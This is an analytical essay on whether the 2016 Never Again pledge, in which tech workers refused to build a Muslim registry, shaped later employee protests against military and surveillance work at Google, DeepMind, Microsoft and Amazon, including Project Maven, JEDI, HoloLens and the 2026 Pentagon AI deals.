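# The Never Again pledge as a precedent for tech workers' refusals over AI and military work

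## The 2016 pledge and the organizing around it

In the Never Again pledge, workers in the US technology industry publicly promised not to build databases for the US government to target people by race, religion or national origin, and to resign if their employers forced them to build one. The organizers posted the pledge at neveragain.tech on 13 December 2016, five weeks after Donald Trump won his first presidential election. By the time they stopped taking names, 2,843 people had signed, according to Fast Company (2018), including employees of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. They signed as individuals, and no company joined the pledge.

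Since then, workers at several of those companies have objected to military contracts, the sale of face recognition, and work for the immigration authorities. In *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, Tarnoff argues that the pledge both anticipated and inspired key elements of this movement. The dates are enough to show that it anticipated them, but showing that it inspired them requires other evidence.

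### The registry and the companies

In November 2015 a reporter asked Trump, then a candidate, whether the country should have a database that tracks Muslims. Trump replied that there should be "a lot of systems" beyond databases. Later that week an interviewer asked if he was ruling out a database of all Muslims, and he said "No, not at all." During the campaign he tried to walk the remarks back, but still promised mass deportations. The idea returned after the election, when photographers caught Kris Kobach, the Kansas secretary of state and a member of the transition team, on his way into a meeting with Trump. He was holding a list of proposals that included reviving an old register of foreign visitors.

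The Intercept spent two weeks asking nine firms whether they would sell goods, services, information or consulting to help create a national Muslim registry, and reported the results in *Of Nine Tech Companies, Only Twitter Says It Would Refuse to Help* (2016). Twitter said no. Microsoft would not talk about hypotheticals, the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton declined to comment, and Facebook, Google, Apple, IBM, SRA International and CGI gave no answer.

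The pledge went up on 13 December, the day before President-elect Trump met technology executives at Trump Tower, including Tim Cook of Apple, Larry Page of Google's parent Alphabet, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook. Leigh Honeywell, who led the organizers, said in *How Technology Workers Are Organizing to Resist Trump* (Yachot, 2017) that they wanted "to change the conversation around this meeting".

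### From a meeting to a text

The pledge grew out of the first meeting of Tech Solidarity, held in late November 2016 at the San Francisco offices of Stripe, a payments company. Maciej Cegłowski had started the series for tech workers who wanted to oppose the incoming administration. According to neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers*, the meeting's ground rules included rejecting "tech solutionism", the idea that new technical tools can solve social problems on their own, and having members of the affected groups lead any work done on those groups' behalf. Cegłowski described the political aim to the news site Quartz: "We want people to be afraid of the political power of their employees." According to Tarnoff, Tech Solidarity in practice mostly steered donations and volunteers towards non-profits, and later raised money for Democratic candidates.

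Honeywell, a Canadian who managed security at the messaging company Slack, left the Stripe meeting wondering how workers could influence their own employers. She enlisted a friend, the software engineer Ka-Ping Yee, and Valerie Aurora became the other co-organizer. They consulted civil society groups on the draft pledge. More than 50 people eventually helped with the wording, the website or checking names. One of them, Liz Fong-Jones, gave advice and technical support. In 2017 she brought a labour group into Google to explain employees' legal rights to act together.

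Yee explained the choice of target to Fast Company. A government that wants to single out part of the population has to collect information on people and keep it in a database. Engineers build databases, so if enough of them refuse, the government can't carry out the policy.

### What the signers promised

The pledge opens with a line from the journalist Sarah Kendzior, who advises readers to list the things they would never do, because within a year they may be doing them. The signers then introduce themselves as people whose jobs include managing or processing data about others. They refuse to build a database of people based on religious belief or to "facilitate mass deportations of people the government believes to be undesirable".

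The signers then cite IBM's part in digitizing and streamlining the Holocaust, to which the title alludes, and the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. They recall that mass deportations led to the killing of 1.5 million Armenians in Turkey, and they note that the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia happened in their own lifetimes. The IBM case is the most important to the argument because the people involved were technologists who supplied record-keeping, not soldiers or officials. The Armenian case supports the signers' refusal to help with deportations.

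After this the signers turn to what they will do. They refuse to take part in creating databases of identifying information with which the US government could target individuals by race, religion or national origin. Inside their organizations they will press for:

- collecting and keeping less data that would make ethnic or religious targeting possible
- cutting back existing datasets that hold unnecessary racial, ethnic or national-origin data
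- responsibly destroying high-risk datasets, backups included
- good security practice, with end-to-end encryption (which keeps messages unreadable even to the company carrying them) as the default wherever possible
- demanding proper legal process whenever the government asks for user data, even in small amounts

Most of these are precautions against a request that has not yet come, since a company can't hand over data it never collected or has already destroyed.

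Signers also promise to work with colleagues and leaders to correct any misuse of data they discover. If that fails, they promise to speak out publicly and engage in "responsible whistleblowing" that does not endanger users. Those with the authority to do so promise to use every available legal defence to stop the practice, and those without it promise to resign if their organization forces them to take part.

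The pledge's scope limits its use as a precedent. It never mentions weapons, the armed forces or artificial intelligence; the closest it comes is a closing promise to ask critical questions about the fair use of "data and algorithms". An engineer who objected to Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies machine learning to drone footage, could appeal only to its general spirit. Deportation appears in the opening refusals but not in the list of specific commitments. A signer whose employer sold software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, would have to rely on the opening or on the clause about misuse that signers "consider illegal or unethical". That clause is broad, and each signer decides when it applies.

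Tarnoff finds the pledge unclear on how signers would keep their word, while Fast Company describes its steps as a playbook for worker-led resistance. Both are fair. The pledge gives an individual employee with a troubled conscience a usable order of steps, but it offers very little to a group that wants to stop a contract, because it contains no demand to put to management and no plan for withholding work together.

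### Why a pledge and not a petition

The organizers wrote that they had avoided a "vague, principle-oriented petition with unverified signatures" because empty gestures can keep people from taking real action. They checked signatures by hand. They also argued that a public pledge makes people more likely to follow through on a private decision, but they cited no evidence for this and built nothing to follow up on the pledge. *Where to go from here*, on neveragain.tech, calls the pledge "a personal, individual commitment" and invites others to help signers keep it.

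The organizers warned that signers could lose their jobs, struggle to find new ones, or face harassment or government persecution, and they thought members of marginalized groups were especially at risk. They therefore asked supporters not to pressure anyone into signing.

In a Fast Company interview extracted at Digital.NYC, Honeywell derided petitions as supplication and described a pledge as a statement of what people will or won't do in a given circumstance. A petition asks someone else, usually management, to act, and they can refuse. A pledge needs nobody's consent, but it has force only if the people who signed are ready to carry it out. Journalists blurred the two immediately, and Mic's *Tech workers vow not to build Muslim registry* used both words. Tarnoff groups the pledge with the open letters of later campaigns. It resembles them in form, but many of those letters were petitions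 because they asked a chief executive to cancel a contract.

The pledge launched with roughly 60 names, according to Yachot. Reuters, in Fortune's *Tech Employees Vow Not to Help Trump Surveil and Deport Immigrants* (2016), counted more than 100 that afternoon, Mic reported more than 500 the next day, and Tarnoff gives 1,300 within 48 hours. The organizers closed the list after eight days because verifying thousands of names was burning out their volunteers. The final 2,843 signatories were still a small part of the tech workforce. Google alone had 102,000 full-time employees by early 2019.

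By 19 December Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Google had all told journalists that they would not help to build a Muslim registry. Yachot credits the workers' activism, though she was writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, which Honeywell had by then joined. The companies also faced pressure from others. The Intercept's *Following Intercept Report, 22 Organizations Urge Tech Firms to Reject Muslim Registry* (2016) reproduces a letter from advocacy groups, including Amnesty International and Muslim Advocates, that predates the pledge by at least a day. Facebook refused on 14 December, one day after the pledge appeared and just after a company representative had embarrassed it by mistakenly sending a dismissive email to a reporter. The pledge probably added to the pressure, but nobody can now tell how much.

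### Was the registry a straw man?

In that stray email, the Facebook representative likened questions about a Muslim registry to "attacking a straw man". If the objection is right, the pledge is weaker, because people risk nothing by promising to resign over something that will never happen. Some evidence supported the objection. The Intercept's *Facebook Finally Says It Will Not Help Build Muslim Registry* (2016) quotes the company's statement that "No one has asked us to build a Muslim registry", and several transition aides told Reuters that the new administration would not revive the old register of visitors.

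That register did exist, however. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government set up the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS), which required men and boys from 25 countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, to be fingerprinted, photographed and interviewed. The Christian Science Monitor's *True menace or 'straw man'?* puts the number registered at more than 80,000, with no reported terrorism convictions as a result. Kobach had helped devise the system, and said he and about a dozen immigration advisers had discussed introducing a registry by executive order. The law professor Peter Spiro thought a revived NSEERS would probably survive in court, because constitutional protections against discrimination by nationality are weak at the border. A list of every Muslim in the country was a remote prospect, but a register by nationality had a precedent and was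 supported by an adviser close to Trump.

The Obama administration then removed the framework for it by abolishing the rules behind NSEERS, which the Department of Homeland Security had stopped using in 2011. *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016), effective on 23 December, gave administrative reasons: newer systems already captured the same data, and the department's inspector general had recommended abolition in 2012. It did not mention the pledge, and there is no good reason to credit the pledge with the change. *Obama to Dismantle Visitor Registry Before Trump Can Revive It* (Goodman and Nixon, 2016) reports that more than 50 House Democrats had asked for the change in a letter dated 1 December, before the pledge existed. *Understanding the Final Rule Ending NSEERS* (Wadhia) treats the rule as a win for Muslim, Arab and South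 Asian organizations after nearly 15 years of work.

The Trump administration never commissioned the Muslim database, so the signers' promise to resign rather than build it was never tested. The Facebook representative was right on this point. But immigration agents already relied on commercial software for deportations. Gilbert Bernstein, a Stanford doctoral student who joined a protest in January 2017, complained that companies could safely disown a "Muslim registry" while comparable databases already existed: "They just play games with the terms." The Intercept (2024) later asked technology companies a new version of its question, this time about mass deportation.

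### The Tech Workers Coalition

The pledge left no organization behind, but many of the people it had stirred up joined the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC), an older volunteer network that helps tech workers organize at work. Tan and Redwine (2026) date its founding to 2014 in *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)*. Its founders were Rachel Melendes, a former tech company cafeteria worker who became an organizer for the union Unite Here, and Matt Schaefer, a software engineer. They held that cooks, content moderators and drivers were as much tech workers as programmers were, and that even well-paid programmers had interests opposed to those of management. Tan and Redwine are long-standing members, so their description of the coalition's influence calls for some caution, but Tarnoff gives the same founding date and much the same account.

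Trump's election filled TWC's meetings. On 25 November 2016, before the pledge appeared, TWC announced that it would help a service workers' union organize security guards in Silicon Valley. In 2017, members who were engineers at Facebook helped organize the company's cafeteria staff by handing out bilingual flyers and signing union organizers in as guests. About five hundred cafeteria workers had joined by June, and they won their union a month later. The engineers learned skills that no one had learned from the pledge, such as how to find a point of leverage and how to measure support across a workplace.

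On 18 January 2017 TWC took the anti-registry campaign to the Palo Alto headquarters of Palantir, a data-analysis company that Trump's adviser Peter Thiel co-founded and whose software immigration agents already used. Between 60 and 70 people, including employees of Facebook, Google and Intel, protested in the rain. They wanted Palantir to disclose how it guarded against abuse of two government systems it had worked on, and to dismantle them if it could not prevent abuse. Palantir served free coffee and repeated that it would take no part in a Muslim registry, which did not address these demands. BuzzFeed News' *Palantir Tried To Placate Protesters With Free Philz Coffee* describes the protest as taking "a page" from the Never Again organizers. The protest also had its own pledge, in which Stanford students and alumni promised not to work for Palantir.

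The Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) spread from the Bay Area to New York, Seattle, Boston, Washington, Berlin and Bangalore. Thousands of people joined its online chat, where workers at different companies traded tactics and sometimes met colleagues from their own company for the first time. Tan and Redwine write that many of the people who ran the public campaigns of 2018 were TWC members. In 2024, organizers in the Bay Area restarted their chapter after several years of low activity.

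In 2026 the coalition mainly trains and connects people. It scheduled a two-day organizing conference in New York for October, and it publishes advice for workers whose employers are imposing AI on them. In *Corporate Targets for Tech Worker Activism Against ICE*, published in February, TWC member Levi (2026) urged colleagues to target ICE's private contractors as well as the agency's own contracts. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) sees the growing interest in unions at Meta, Google and Microsoft as building on the work of groups like TWC. This work is very different from a list of individual promises, so a protest that includes TWC members may take its methods from the labour movement and none from the pledge.

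### Four tests of influence

Four kinds of evidence can connect a later protest to the pledge:

- Credit: participants said that they drew on it.
- People: its organizers or signers took part.
- Arguments: the same reasons recur, such as the IBM comparison or the duty of those who build a system to answer for its use.
- Method: workers publicly stated what they themselves would refuse to do, up to resignation, where they might have petitioned management.

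Credit to the pledge is the most direct evidence of its influence, provided that it comes from participants and not from a journalist drawing a parallel. Shared people show that ideas could have spread from the pledge to later protests, but not that they did. Shared arguments are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because the arguments predate the pledge. Computer People for Peace campaigned against the Vietnam War in the late 1960s, and in 1971 Caroline Hunter and other workers at Polaroid organized a boycott over the company's support for identity systems in apartheid South Africa. TWC members studied both cases, so a protester in 2018 could have learned from them without ever reading the pledge. A shared method is stronger evidence than shared arguments when the method is a pledge to quit, which is much less common than a petition to an employer.

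The evidence that the pledge influenced the Palantir protest is mixed. Bernstein had been to a Tech Solidarity meeting, the protest shared the pledge's worry about a registry, and the Stanford promise closely copied the pledge's form. But the remark about taking a page from the pledge was the reporter's own, and TWC had been organizing for more than two years by then.

The order of events doesn't show whether the pledge caused what followed. NSEERS ended ten days after the pledge went up, but for reasons that had built up over years. The pledge and the later protests also shared causes: Trump's victory, the sight of executives making peace with him, and a revival of the American left that Tan and Redwine trace to Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign. Those causes could have produced the same protests, in the same order and at the same companies, even if Honeywell had written nothing after the Stripe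 meeting.

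## Google: Project Maven, the AI Principles and their reversal

The later protest that the pledge most plausibly shaped was at Google. In 2018 employees there got the company to give up a drone contract with the Pentagon, and one of their leaders called the campaign "the Never Again pledge in action". Google then promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its AI models for any lawful purpose.

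### The campaign against Maven

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017. Google's software was to label buildings, vehicles and other objects in drone footage so that Air Force analysts could pick out targets faster. The contract was made through another firm, ECS Federal, and barred press releases unless both sides agreed.

Tarnoff's interview with an organizer who used the pseudonym Kim is the fullest account of what happened inside the company. Kim wanted other tech workers to organize too, so the account may be too favorable to the campaign, but press reports and leaked emails support its main points. Employees in several departments, including the AI lab DeepMind, began objecting to Project Maven in the autumn of 2017. They complained through official channels and to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, but the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed their concerns.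 Early in 2018 they described the project in a post on Google's internal social network. Greene replied that the work was strictly non-offensive, and many colleagues challenged her in the comments.

The group then helped write an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Its two requests, reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018), were that Google cancel the project immediately and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology. About a hundred people signed on the first night, and a thousand had signed within a day. At a company-wide meeting that day, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice employees had beyond the question session. As Kim recalls, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin answered that being allowed to ask was the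 voice she had. Another five or six hundred people signed that day, and a thousand more the next.

The campaign had no central leadership. One group tracked resignations, another asked about Maven at every company-wide meeting, and a third made so many memes that managers began using them to gauge discontent. Management responded with three two-hour meetings for the American, European and Asian offices, open to any employee. Kim remembers managers repeating that ethics was hard and that the business could not wait for them to settle it. An attendee told Gizmodo (2018) that the company's debates had included speakers on both sides.

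Support also came from outside Google. In April the Tech Workers Coalition started a petition asking Google to abandon Maven and asking other companies, including IBM and Amazon, to refuse Pentagon work. In May three academics published an open letter through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC counted 1,179 signatories by 25 June, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Kim thought the letter gave the campaign credibility and put particular pressure on Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist and a Stanford professor.

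Greene had told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes sales staff who expected $15 million over 18 months and a budget that would eventually reach $250 million a year. They also called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, which led to the $10 billion JEDI contract. Li warned colleagues in one email about what would happen if the media decided Google was secretly building AI weapons. Kim believed that exposing management's claims did as much damage as anything the organizers did.

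The emails appeared on 31 May. The next day Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in March 2019. Kim was surprised, because months of campaigning had seemed to achieve little, and still wanted Google to cancel at once. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* attributes the decision to the backlash. It is harder to say which part mattered most. Google announced the decision to staff about two months after the letter became public, about two weeks after news of the resignations and one day after the emails leaked.

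### How many signed, and how many left

Signature counts differ mainly because people kept signing. The New York Times reported more than 3,100 in early April, and Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 in mid-May. The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift* gave more than 4,000 by August, and Tarnoff gives nearly 5,000. The final total was therefore between 4,000 and 5,000.

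The number of resignations is less certain. Gizmodo and The Intercept both reported about a dozen in May, but Tarnoff writes of "dozens". Kim's colleagues kept a list, so Tarnoff may have had better information. But a dozen is the safer figure, because Gizmodo had talked to several of the employees who were leaving and to people familiar with the internal document that collected their reasons.

### The pledge's part in it

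When Tarnoff asked why tech workers were standing up to the Pentagon now, Kim traced it to Trump's election, the fear of a Muslim registry and the pledge. This is direct credit from a participant, but Kim was one organizer among many and was speaking after the campaign had won. Kim also pointed to practical difficulties that the pledge had left out. No manager will name a project "Muslim database", so workers have to recognize the objectionable project themselves, and saying no to it "takes a lot of actual organizing effort".

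There is less evidence that the same people took part in both the pledge and the Maven petition. Google employees had signed the pledge, and Liz Fong-Jones links its organizers to labour organizing at Google. But the Maven petition was internal and its leaders mostly stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't compare the two lists of names. The Tech Workers Coalition is a more visible connection between the two efforts.

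The letter to Pichai and the pledge both argue that people who build a system share responsibility for its use. The letter also appealed to Google's reputation and its users' trust, which are reasons for a company to act, and the pledge makes no similar appeal. Kim's description of the academics' warning used a comparison with building the atomic bomb, while the pledge had used IBM and the Holocaust.

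The letter was a petition of the kind that Honeywell had derided. The resignations were closer in method to the pledge, but they went further than the pledge, which called for resignation only as a last resort. One person who left told Gizmodo, "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave." Some of those who left also had wider complaints, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and executives' growing secrecy.

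### What the AI Principles allowed

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Casilli (2018) pointed out straight away, in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its*, that the principles did not rule out military customers. The employees had asked Google to ban all warfare technology, for its contractors as well as itself, but they got a narrower promise that Google alone would interpret.

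Google's withdrawal from Project Maven did not end its involvement in military work. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that an unnamed company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier. Walker also listed other military work Google was still exploring, including cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care. That July, The Intercept (2019) reported workers' complaints that Google was now helping the Pentagon's AI suppliers with money and technology while its own name stayed off the contracts.

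In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract bars the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not aimed at sensitive military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Workers opposed to the deal organized as No Tech for Apartheid, and Google fired some of them after a protest in April 2024. The group told Fortune (2024) that it had not heard from any executive about its concerns in three years. In 2018, by contrast, executives had opened three meetings to the entire workforce.

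In February 2025 Google removed the promise on weapons and surveillance from its published principles. The promise was company policy, not part of a contract with staff, so Google could withdraw it without asking them.

### The 2026 Pentagon deal

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the contract states that the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts found nothing in it that obliges the Pentagon to respect those limits. Google has no veto over how the military uses the models, and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The term "lawful" is also broad. The experts say current US law lets agencies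 buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it into detailed pictures of people's lives.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought that OpenAI, unlike Google, had secured what looked like a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

Hundreds of employees had already urged Pichai to refuse all classified work. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. They objected to classified work because classified networks are cut off from the public internet and employees would never learn of harmful uses. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* counts more than 560 signatures, including those of over 20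 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers. The letter had about 600 signatures when Google signed the deal and about 1,000 a week later. Management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military and would continue to.

Google also knew how the Pentagon might respond to a refusal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had turned down a contract with the same "any lawful purpose" language. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but Google accepted the terms.

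### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Kim heard this objection often during the Maven campaign. As a prediction about the Pentagon, it has mostly come true. Amazon and other companies had competed for the Maven work in 2017, and a new contractor was ready when Google left. The project continued for years afterward, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that the US has used Maven for targeting in the Iran war. In 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's. No one has shown that the 2018 protests delayed the military's use of AI.

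Kim answered that workers who refuse at one company encourage workers at others to do the same. Some evidence supports this. Within months of Google's decision, employees at Microsoft and Salesforce petitioned against immigration contracts, and Amazon employees objected to the sale of face recognition to the police. They also had grievances of their own, so Google's example doesn't fully explain their protests. More recently, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes staff of two competitors jointly asking for limits on military AI.

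Refusal has spread less readily from one company to another. OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's limits but then signed a deal with the Pentagon. After a senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. That was a real concession, but OpenAI still supplies the military.

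The objection is also weaker against a personal pledge than against a campaign to stop a project. An engineer who refuses to help build a weapon has kept the pledge even if a competitor builds it. But Ka-Ping Yee wanted refusals to stop the policy itself, and a walkout at one company can't do that when so many other suppliers are willing.

### Why the workers lost leverage

Google's employees had more influence in 2018 partly because Google needed them more. Since then, layoffs and cost-cutting have made tech workers easier to threaten, and managers hope AI will replace some engineers. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that well-paid tech staff had never been especially well organized.

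She also said that Google's management learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network, the kind of place where the Maven objectors had published their first post. The closures may explain the slower response in 2026 better than layoffs do. In 2018 the letter to Pichai gained a thousand signatures in a day, while a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had never heard of the 2026 letter or even of the deal. Layoffs are an especially poor explanation at DeepMind, which according to Steinhorn has had none in years because its researchers are so hard to replace.

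In 2018 Google stood out as the company helping with drone warfare, but by May 2026 most of its rivals had signed similar deals and the one that refused was in court. Another DeepMind researcher said employees' leverage is always indirect, in that they point out a problem and make a project too much trouble to continue. By 2026, however, the Pentagon had also made it harder for companies to refuse.

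### Two resignations

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he recounts lobbying Dean over lunch, messaging the chief executive directly and drafting a framework of limits and oversight for government AI contracts. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed the framework, but Google never evaluated it. Turner also recalls Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, insisting that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Hassabis and his two co-founders had signed a pledge in 2018 not to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

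Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She learned about Nimbus after joining DeepMind in 2023, and in August 2025 she returned from maternity leave and began pressing her team to discuss it. A senior manager refused to put it on a meeting agenda. When the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. She urged colleagues to "stay human" in a letter quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

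Liguori risked a lawsuit by speaking publicly, because her contract banned her for life from disparaging the company. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticized Google. The Never Again pledge had asked signers to speak out and, if necessary, resign, and Liguori did both. But she worked on electricity grids and, like many who left over Maven, was objecting to work done elsewhere in the company.

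### The union drive in London

Liguori had been part of an effort to unionize DeepMind that began after Google dropped its weapons promise. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that only union members voted, not the whole staff. The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to end military use of its AI by the US and Israel, restore the 2018 promise, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

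Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). A CWU official complained that Google had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as box-ticking, while Google maintained that it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot whose result binds the employer. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) puts the group that would qualify at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Steinhorn's figure of 1,200 seems to cover the whole London office. At the start of December the organizers were still waiting for a vote but expected one soon.

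Legislation that took effect in April gives the unions some help by simplifying recognition and lowering some of its thresholds. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a new right of access to workplaces led Google to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices.

The demand for a right to refuse is the closest Google's workers have come to the pledge since 2018, although the organizers told Steinhorn they were inspired by a leaderless student movement in Serbia. The right would also improve on the pledge in an important way by letting researchers refuse work and keep their jobs.

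Management argues that a union could bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, and not over which contracts the company takes or who works on them. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from a campaign across the wider company, gives this argument some support, because it asks for bargaining on only those three subjects. Winning a ballot would therefore probably not force Google to negotiate over a right to refuse, and staff would need another way to press for it. The CWU has mentioned "research strikes", in which researchers would stop improving core products such as Gemini. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike, but told Steinhorn that one was not close.

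## Microsoft and Amazon: objections that management rejected

In 2018 and 2019, workers at Microsoft and Amazon tried to repeat what Google's employees had achieved over Maven. They objected to a Pentagon cloud contract, an army headset and the sale of face recognition to the police, and management turned them down each time. The cloud contract and the headset later failed, and Amazon eventually suspended police use of its face recognition, but the workers' letters contributed little to these outcomes.

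### JEDI

The Pentagon wanted the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, to be the main data store for the US armed forces worldwide. It planned to award the contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to a single company. In the same week of October 2018, Google dropped out and Microsoft announced that it would bid.

That Friday, 12 October, writers signing as "Employees of Microsoft" published a post on the site Medium that urged, "Microsoft, don't bid on JEDI". They said they had not joined the company "with the intent of ending lives and enhancing lethality". A senior Pentagon official had used the same word in March, when he or she said the new cloud would increase lethality. The employees also complained that secrecy made it "nearly impossible to know what we as workers would be building". They asked, in extracts reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's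 *An open letter to Microsoft*, what Microsoft's AI principles were and how staff would find out if their work was aiding surveillance or killing.

The post had little chance of stopping the bid. According to FedScoop's *‘Don’t bid on JEDI,’ employees tell Microsoft* (2018), it went up hours after bids were due, and Microsoft had submitted one. The writers did not disclose how many people had signed, and nothing on the page linked the account to Microsoft staff. A Microsoft spokesperson told FedScoop that the company could not verify the letter but always encouraged employees to share their views.

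The writers' precedent was Google, where they believed workers had left executives "with no choice but to pull out of the bid". They held up the people who had taken action at Google, Salesforce and Amazon as examples. Only their closing appeal resembled the Never Again pledge. It asked employees of every tech company to find out how their work would be used and then to "act according to your principles".

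Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied on the Microsoft blog later that year, the day after he and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed the matter with staff. He wrote that Microsoft had worked with the Defense Department for four decades and that the people who defend the country should have its best technology. He noted that civilians control the US military through the executive branch, Congress and the courts, and he thought a company that left the market would have less say in how the military used new technology. Employees who did not want to work on a project could seek a move to another team, with help from human resources. This offer helped individuals who objected to the work, but it did not meet the demand that Microsoft withdraw from the competition.

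The Pentagon awarded the cloud contract to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon, the early favourite, sued, alleging that Trump had interfered because he saw its founder, Jeff Bezos, as a political enemy. The Defense Department's inspector general found no evidence of this, although White House officials had restricted the inquiry. *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft* (Nix and Capaccio, 2021) reports that a judge allowed the lawsuit to continue in April 2021 and that the Pentagon cancelled the contract on 6 July.

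The Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* attributes JEDI's cancellation to changed needs and advances in the industry. John Sherman, the department's acting chief information officer, denied that the prospect of endless litigation was the main reason. That account is hard to accept as complete, because Pentagon officials had said earlier in the year that they might scrap JEDI if the court refused to dismiss Amazon's claims. Microsoft also described the choice as one between "a years-long litigation battle" and some other path, in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Pentagon cancels $10 billion JEDI contract with Microsoft* (2021). Neither explanation includes the employees' letter as a cause.

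The Pentagon then divided the work among several suppliers. GovCon Wire's *DOD Invites 4 Companies to Bid on Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability Contract* (2021) reports that the Pentagon asked four companies to compete, including Google. The Microsoft writers had admired Google's withdrawal three years earlier.

### The HoloLens headset

HoloLens is a Microsoft headset that lays computer graphics over the wearer's view. In November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract for a military version, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). The contract could have led to an order of more than 100,000 headsets. The Army wanted night vision, targeting and threat recognition in one device, and gave "increased lethality" as one of its aims.

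On 22 February 2019 a group called "Microsoft Workers" published a letter to Nadella and Smith, which Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) prints in full. The group demanded that Microsoft cancel its headset contract, stop developing any weapons technology, and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce that policy. Their case was easier to make than that of the JEDI writers, because the headset was meant for combat, while a cloud can hold payroll records as well as targeting data. They argued that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before, but had never previously "crossed the line into weapons development".

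They also objected that Smith's offer of transfers came too late for many engineers, who had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed and had expected it to help people design buildings, learn surgery or play the piano. A promise not to build something also fails to cover work that is already finished, and the pledge addressed that problem only for the misuse of data.

A representative told Axios that more than 50 employees, all anonymous, were behind the letter. Within days organizers told CNN (2019) that more than 100 had signed, and a news story preserved on a mailing list, Nexa's *Nadella*, gave the number as about 250. The letter opens like a pledge, with "we refuse to create technology for warfare and oppression". But the signers did not say they would stop work or resign if Microsoft kept the contract, and they did not mention the Never Again pledge or IBM.

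Nadella replied within three days, at a trade fair in Barcelona where he was launching the next HoloLens. He told CNN that Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He promised to keep talking with employees, and Microsoft kept the contract.

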